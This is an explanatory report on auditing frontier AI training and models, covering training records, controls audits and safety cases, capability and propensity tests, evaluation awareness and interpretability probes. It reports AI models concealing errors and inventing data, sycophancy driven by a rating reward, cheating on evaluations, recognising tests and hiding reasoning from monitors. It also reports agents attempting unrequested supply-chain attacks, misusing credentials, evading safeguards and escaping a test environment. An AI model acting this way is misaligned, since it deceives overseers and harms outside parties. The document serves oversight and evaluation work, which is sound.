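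Choi and colleagues say that their scheme does not apply to reinforcement learning. The model generates its own training text during training, so there is no dataset to hash beforehand. If the developer has logged every attempt and score, an auditor could still recalculate the resulting update to the model, but it is harder to confirm that the attempts are genuine. Rerunning the same checkpoint gives different answers because its words are sampled partly at random, and the simulated computers it worked on may no longer exist. The auditor could calculate how likely the checkpoint was to produce each logged attempt, which might expose text from another source. But that would not reveal whether the firm had generated many more attempts and trained only on a selected few.

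The records are also too long to read. NVIDIA uses 8,192 attempts per batch, and reading them at a minute each would take one person more than three working weeks. To check the scores, the auditor needs the exact version of every program and model that graded the attempts. If the model was merged from several specialist models, the auditor needs a separate set of these records for each one. Training on synthetic data adds the records of the models that generated the data.

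AI also writes much of the training code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* cites a June 2026 figure from Anthropic that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's internal code. It also reports that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. An auditor would normally ask a program's author what the program is supposed to do. Here the author is usually a model, and the engineer who approved the code may know it less well than one who wrote it. Re-running the training doesn't help, because if a scoring program contains a bug, the auditor's copy contains it too and the weights still match.

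### What developers have discovered late

A developer can keep an accurate record of training even when the training has effects nobody intended. For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company's pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy.

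Re-running this training would have produced the same flattering model and confirmed that the record was accurate. An auditor reading the record would have seen the new reward, but OpenAI's engineers knew about it and did not foresee its effect. The fault became clear only when large numbers of people used the model.

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on misbehaviour by its models during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said that models often followed instructions to hide mistakes. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, drawing on TechCrunch, describes similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave notes advising future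 versions to conceal their errors.

The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) dates the earliest of the six cases to October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI announced the six reports. Neither newspaper gives the date OpenAI discovered the case, so the company may have noticed it well before the announcement. OpenAI said the reports describe individual cases and don't show how common such behaviour is.

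Some faults develop too gradually to show up in any one segment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint work between Apollo, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI. They found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. To see this trend, an auditor needs to test checkpoints from several stages of the run.

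Developers catch some faults before release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. That suggests OpenAI thinks it can fix the problem in post-training, which is the stage that re-running the training checks least well.

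### Auditing the controls instead

Financial auditors check whether a company's controls work, such as a rule that two people must approve large payments, and then examine a sample of transactions. An auditor of AI training could likewise check who can change the data, whether anyone can edit the logs, who reviewed the graders, and whether an alarm actually stops a training run. These checks don't require a cluster of chips, and they work for reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

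*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what such reviews could cover. Reviewing the model itself gives the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but the findings go out of date quickly and the work needs specialists, who are scarce. Reviews of logging, access controls and monitoring stay valid longer, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills. Reviews of who can approve or stop a training run are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid the longest. The paper is about internal auditors who report to the company's board, but an outside auditor would face much the same choice.

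OpenAI's version of this approach builds on safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, arguing that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

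OpenAI's guidelines address several of the faults described above. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI wants developers to have both AI agents and people review the training datasets, and to adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans. Developers should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them.

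*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model's outputs, for instance to generate data or grade other models, so that they can undo the effects. This last rule would help an auditor trace some of a model's lineage, which merged models and synthetic data otherwise obscure.

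By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has also let outsiders test some of the claims in them. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, including Apollo and METR, which both test frontier models. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints, logged attempts and the company's monitoring records. Apollo will test four claims, the first of which is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

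This is far more pipeline access than CAISI's announced agreements describe, but OpenAI controls much of it. UA.News reports that the company may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo can say publicly how these limits affected its conclusions, so readers will know about some of the gaps.

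A check of controls would probably have passed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had run its tests and consulted expert testers but had no control aimed at flattery. Mowshowitz similarly worries that under the new guidelines, a safety case that lists risks one by one will cover only those that somebody thought of. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when the safeguards stop it.

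Accounting is also an imperfect comparison because a financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, whereas usually nobody outside the developer has an independent record of a training run. Storage that nobody can overwrite protects a transcript from later changes, but it doesn't prove that the transcript was complete when the firm saved it. Re-running a few segments of training is the nearest equivalent to the bank's confirmation, but it works mainly for pre-training. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so an auditor would need both.

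Neither CAISI's announced agreements nor China's Article 19 clearly gives officials the records they would need for either check. Published weights aren't enough, because re-running the training also requires the intermediate checkpoints and the data.

Both governments could start by requiring developers to fix the random seed before a large run and to keep the checkpoints, hashes and logs. At two bytes per parameter, all 800 checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Ultra's weights would take up about 880 terabytes, or roughly 40 large hard disks. The optimiser's state would take up several times as much, but storing it would still be a small expense for a firm that can afford the training run.

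## Testing how the model behaves

Re-running part of the training can confirm that a developer's records are accurate, but somebody has to run the finished model to see what it does. Capability tests measure what a model can do when a skilled tester tries to get its best performance. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do by default, such as whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would be easier.

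Capability and propensity tests need opposite set-ups. In a capability test, the tester removes safeguards, supplies tools and tells the model exactly what to achieve, because a single success proves the ability. In a propensity test, the tester leaves the safeguards on, avoids hinting at the bad behaviour and counts how often it occurs. Telling a model to attack a network doesn't show whether it would attack one on its own. CAISI's published evaluations mostly test capability, while China's required tests mostly check whether a chatbot will produce forbidden content.

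### A CAISI evaluation, step by step

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. CAISI could test it without an agreement with the company because Z.ai had published the weights.

The evaluators first chose their tasks, including nine capability benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. One of these, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. In another, PortBench, the model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private so that developers can't train on it.

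CAISI then downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API, so Z.ai could not see the questions. It checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

CAISI then tried to draw out as much of the model's ability as possible, which testers call elicitation. It used the maximum reasoning setting and, for mathematics, a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. On longer tasks the model worked as an agent with tools, typically with a budget of 500,000 or a million tokens per task. CAISI tested the American comparison models with their outer filters switched off. It did not remove the refusals trained into any model's weights, so an attacker who removes them from GLM-5.2 might get more from it than CAISI did.

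Scoring was mostly automatic. ExploitBench awards 16 flags for stages ranging from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. CAISI reports the percentage of flags captured. PortBench runs hidden tests on the rewritten tool.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
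| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Finally, CAISI combined the scores with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ))

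CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks and put the models' abilities on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

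CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar results from its own cyber tests, in which GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Developers reported better results than CAISI did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but only models about eight months old on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped those V4 Pro did well on.

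The GLM-5.2 report also includes some propensity tests. CAISI sent the model 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build working attacks. Its refusals seem to depend on whether a request sounds malicious. An auditor who had used only the 30 requests would therefore have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

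### China's question bank

In China, developers write their own test questions. The 2024 filing standard from TC260 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 content risks, with monthly updates. It recommends at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. For the assessment, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people read the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The company also repeats the test twice, checking the answers once with keyword filters and once with classifiers. Each repeat uses at least 1,000 questions and the same pass mark.

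TC260 requires the sample and the pass mark but only recommends ("should") the 2,000-question bank. Under its rules, a recommendation can't affect the overall result. The national standard that succeeded this text in November 2025 may have changed the figures.

Another test prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. The company draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The company also draws 300 that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these.

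A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to enforce the 90% pass mark. A model that gave bad answers to 12% of a 2,000-question bank would pass less than 1% of the time. But the pass mark applies to all the risks together. A risk with 50 questions in the bank contributes about 25 to the sample, so a model could fail every question on inciting subversion and still score 97.5% if it answered the rest acceptably. It might also pass the refusal test. A risk with the minimum 20 questions in that test's bank of 500 would account for about 12 of the 300 questions sampled, and the limit is 15 failures. Officials would probably still reject such a model at filing, because they do their own testing and care most about subjects like subversion. They could more easily miss a failure on a less sensitive subject.

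The larger weakness is that the developer knows the questions and can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. The score it reports is then weak evidence of how the model would answer other questions. CAISI avoids this problem by using a private benchmark. A Chinese regulator could do the same by keeping its own secret set of questions and running them through the test accounts that developers already provide.

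### What 1,000 clean answers can rule out

A model that gives no bad answers to 1,000 questions does far better than China requires. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a clean sample of training data. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would give three million bad answers a day.

This assumes that users' prompts resemble the test questions. A question bank full of forbidden subjects is probably harder than ordinary use, which would make the real number lower. But some users deliberately look for phrasings that the test doesn't cover.

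To rule out a failure rate *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* answers without a failure. The table gives rough costs for different rates, assuming 1,000 tokens for a chat answer, a million for an agent's task, and a minute to read each answer. Tokens are priced at DeepSeek's rate for V4 Pro, $3.48 per million output tokens.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failures a day at a billion prompts | Clean results needed | Cost of chat answers | Cost of agent tasks | Reading the chat answers |
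|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 million | 1,000 | $3.50 | $3,500 | 17 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | $100 | $100,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 3 million | $10,000 | $10 million | 24 working years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 3 billion | $10 million | $10 billion | 24,000 working years |

For chatbots, generating answers costs little, and judging them is the bottleneck. A second model can judge them, but like the classifiers that screen training data, it will raise false alarms and miss some real failures. For agents, even running enough tasks to detect failures becomes too expensive well before the failure rate gets as low as one in a billion.

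Serious failures by agents can be rare enough that a small test misses them. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a software security firm, describes a simulation in which 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, about one per 1,600 tasks, a test of 1,000 such tasks would produce no serious flags slightly more than half the time. In one flagged case, the model extracted a login credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

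Testers can find rare failures more efficiently by searching for them than by sampling at random. CAISI did this with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran a program that develops attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This kind of search can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't measure how often ordinary use would trigger it.

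### Where the tests run out

Some tests have become too easy. In CAISI's results, all four models in the table above score between 97% and 100% on OTIS AIME, a set of 30 school competition problems. GLM-5.2 scores higher than Opus 4.8 on this test, although Opus 4.8 leads by 19 points on PortBench. Each OTIS AIME problem is worth more than three points, so the benchmark can no longer rank leading models.

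This is more serious when it happens to tests of dangerous abilities. AISI's best-known cyber test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network that a model has to break into in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and was the second model to do so. By July 2026 the most capable American models were completing 28.5 steps on average, which leaves little room to measure more capable ones. Yet finishing all 32 steps would not prove that a model could break into a well-run company, because the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

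Testing is also difficult because models cheat. AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested tried this at least sometimes in AISI's cyber evaluations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. If the scoring program checks only the final result, it will count successful cheating as skill.

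Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to count it. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and passes another 12 by cheating. Its score is 50% if the cheated tasks count as failures, 57% if the tester leaves them out and 62% if they count as successes.

Reading the record of an agent's actions, not just the result, helps testers tell skill from cheating. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake in the process. A tester who checks only the booking will miss the mistake. These records are long, so testers increasingly need software to search them. AISI has released a tool called Transect for this purpose.

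Testers are also building new benchmarks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 unpublished chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI). About 30 models have taken the test, and the best got roughly 67% right, so the test can still measure improvement. Because the questions could serve good or bad purposes, it also measures propensity, meaning how willing models are to answer. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and their willingness did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

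A harder question is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, which specialists call uplift. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to public comment until 22 February. The method is still in draft, which supports Khan's objection that there are no accepted ways yet to measure the most serious risks.

### Ability gained after the test

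A capability test measures a model with particular tools and a particular budget, and users can change both. The position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a model can become more capable while its weights stay the same.

One is to use more computing on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. AISI has also reported that raising the computing limits in its agent tests changes the ability it measures. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 up to a million tokens for a hard cyber challenge, while "The Last Ones" allows 100 million. Even 100 million tokens would cost no more than about $350 at V4 Pro's prices, so an attacker could easily outspend the testers.

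Better tools also help a model do more. Google's Big Sleep combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and it was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers try to anticipate such systems when they test, but they can't try every combination of model and tools that outsiders will invent, and anyone can copy a good design once it is public.

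Restricted data can give a model abilities that neither its developer nor an ordinary auditor could measure. A government might connect a model to its secret list of software flaws or to unpublished research on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. They admit that the effect is hard to estimate for secret material. State testers have an advantage over private ones because they can test the model with such data. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing.

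Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, accept that the underlying model may remain the main limit on ability. They want governments to keep testing models but add other controls. They also favour asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, which is a more modest question than what the model is capable of. An audit might then report that a skilled team with public tools, $10,000 of computing and two weeks failed to produce a working attack. A finding this specific, unlike a general statement that the model is safe, shows when the auditor needs to test again, for instance when $10,000 buys ten times as much computing.

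### When the model recognises the test

Propensity tests depend on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

The size of this distortion depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test and never in the runs where it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the tester will measure a rate of 0.8%, a modest error. If it recognises 95% of them, the tester will measure 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. An auditor should therefore report the rate of misbehaviour separately for runs where the model shows no sign of recognising the test.

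Even that correction works only if the model writes down its suspicions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning from alerting a monitor under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where OpenAI told it to do so. The company found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. Still, the measured share of aware runs is best treated as a minimum, and finding the rest may require looking at the model's internal activity.

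OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, revised six days after publication), the newest American system card to address the problem, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The card also tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Comparable Chinese documents are scarce because Chinese firms publish few safety results of any kind. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, agent security or safeguards.

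Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sealed test environment and let it investigate. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model being tested by a government might find the same clues.

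A model may also underperform on purpose, and a score alone can't distinguish that from a real lack of ability.

### What government testers have found

Despite these limits, state testers have found serious problems, and the clearest recent cases come from Britain. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being asked, and did so more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on.

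OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The simulation that Socket describes fits this, with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. This is compatible with the problem that AISI found, because a model's propensity to break restrictions depends on the situation. Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday office tasks but worse when a tempting way to reach its goal involves somebody else's software. An average over many situations would have hidden that problem.

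Testing can also cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident, and has since changed the security of its test systems.

The best-documented finding on a Chinese model comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two bodies published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company's planned deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed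 the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That one success led the testers to conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, given a way into the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Frontier Security, a private American firm, later found that Kimi K3 could bypass a test environment AISI had developed and reach information outside it, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. Ding and Anderson report for Bloomberg that the model did not try to break into other companies' websites.

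It is hard to tell whether either home government had found the same problems. CAISI can test OpenAI's models before release, but it has apparently published no comparable finding on Astra. Its public reports since 2025 focus on Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and include American models mainly for comparison. The last joint British and American reports devoted to American models on AISI's list cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and date from late 2024.

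CAISI may have stopped even this limited publishing. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports still came out in July, but the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that findings could be altered or muted. There are good reasons to keep some cyber results secret, but if CAISI did find that Astra attacks outside software, the companies that maintain such software learned it from London instead.

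In China, the required filing tests don't cover cyber ability, so a model could pass them without anyone learning what British and American testers learned about Kimi K3. Developers have since acted on the risk. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, that Tencent did the same with its Hy4 model, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen without the weights. These steps followed a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. A firm can't reliably reduce an ability without measuring it, so the developers have presumably run their own cyber tests. It is unclear from these steps whether officials have also run tests or rely on the firms' results.

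## Looking inside the model

Auditors want white-box access partly because a model that hides an ability may differ internally from one that lacks it. This access lets them record the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

Activations are easy to copy but hard to interpret. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally. An auditor therefore has no design document that explains what a given activation is for.

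Auditors can use a model's activations to detect a property or to explain a behaviour. A detector might flag a reply as a lie without showing why the model lied. An explanation would identify the steps inside the network that produced the lie. A detector is easier to check than an explanation, because auditors can test it on replies already known to be honest or dishonest.

### Probes

A probe is a small program that reads one property from a model's outputs or activations. To build a lie detector, an auditor collects replies known to be honest or false, runs them through the model again, saves the activations and trains the probe to separate the two groups. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) lists earlier probes for factual falsehoods, strategic deception, harmful code and backdoors. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

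Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used probes to measure what an auditor gains from deeper access. For each of three audit tasks, they varied the probe's size, how many examples it had and how much of the model it could see.

The first task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. With a fairly large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs more of them.

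The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random falsified response above a random honest one. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the classifier's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last internal layer by 0.06 and the first by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. So probes with access to everything averaged only about 0.69.

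Testing a chatbot from outside may still be useful despite the chance result. A chatbot's reply of several paragraphs reveals much more about the question behind it than a yes or no, which reveals almost nothing. The researchers also picked substitute inputs that were hard to notice, and the classifiers were tiny, with fewer than 900 parameters each. An auditor that runs the weights on its own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, avoids this kind of fraud because the developer can't change the answers.

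The third task used real language models, four open ones with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Hidden instructions told the models to answer some true-or-false questions deceptively, and the probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The results, averaged over the models, were:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 (by subtraction) | 0.90 |
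| One internal layer, close to the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given 100 examples and one internal layer thus did better than one given 3,000 examples and no internal layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The benefit of access also varied by model. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on a model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's was also the only model for which more examples could make up for the missing layers.

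Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In two of these, the user stated a harmful purpose, and the model either denied knowing an answer or chose a different one. In a third, the model claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed answers it was close to chance, at 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model. More training examples usually made these results slightly worse, and deeper access did the same for some lies. The researchers suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which the new situations often lacked.

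This drop would be severe in practice. Suppose the scores for lies and honest replies form two bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 83% of lies, while one with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch about 4%. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, the auditor would have to check about 12 false alarms for every lie caught with the first detector, and more than 200 with the second.

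These results only partly support the claim that access is the main obstacle to auditing. Access to the first internal layer helps a lot, so a government limited to an API has good reason to ask for it. But the researchers had every layer they wanted and still couldn't reliably detect unfamiliar lies. They lacked a method that works in new situations, and a law giving inspectors access to the model would not provide one. Auditors also need labelled examples of the lies that worry them, and a frontier model's spontaneous, strategic lies are hard to collect because nobody knows in advance which replies are lies.

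The numbers may change for larger models, since the largest one in the experiment has less than a twentieth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total parameters. Better probes might also get more information from the same access. As a precaution, an auditor can already test every detector on a kind of lie that its builders did not use in training.

### Readable features

An auditor using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Other methods try to list whatever concepts are active. Looking at single neurons doesn't work, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and each neuron helps represent several. Researchers get around this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to learn a large dictionary of patterns called features. Adding up a few features approximately reproduces each activation. Researchers then work out what each feature means, usually from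 the texts that activate it most.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper method at Anthropic, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the model's later outputs, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix per layer, *J*. For an activation *h*, the word scores are approximately:

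scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

*W* is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into words. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation makes the model more likely to say, at that moment or later.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither word. The researchers also showed that the model uses this information. After the model silently chose soccer as its sport, they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, and the model answered "Rugby".

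The patterns the lens can read account for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, but they can strongly affect the model's answers. The researchers split each concept's representation into a readable part and a much larger remainder, then swapped one part at a time. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. However, well-practised processing, such as writing fluent Spanish, happens largely outside the readable part. A harmful habit might become just as automatic, so Gurnee and colleagues decline to call the lens sufficient for monitoring. The lens can also identify only concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers.

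Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two neuroscientists call the discovery an important step towards interpretability. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the method does not depend on Anthropic's own systems.

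### Tracing the path from input to output

A list of active concepts doesn't explain how one led to another. Circuit tracing tries to reconstruct those links for one prompt.

Researchers first train transcoders, networks that use readable features to imitate the model's MLP blocks, the parts that transform the information at each word. They then replace the blocks with the transcoders, run a prompt through this substitute model, and calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the final answer. This produces a graph with thousands of links, and software removes the weak ones. People usually work out the final circuit from the graph, as human experts did in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

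The substitute doesn't imitate the model perfectly, so researchers add a correction wherever the two differ. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the corrected version behaves exactly like the original, but only on the prompt being studied. Each new prompt needs new corrections and a new graph. Researchers can't interpret the corrections, so the more the output depends on them, the more of the model's behavior remains unexplained.

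One of the newest measurements comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a substitute for Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with eight billion parameters. The substitute uses 360 active features per token and leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP blocks' outputs unexplained, rising to roughly 40% in some middle layers. The traces scored 0.62 on a strict measure, which counts only paths that run from input to output entirely through readable features, and 0.90 on a more lenient one.

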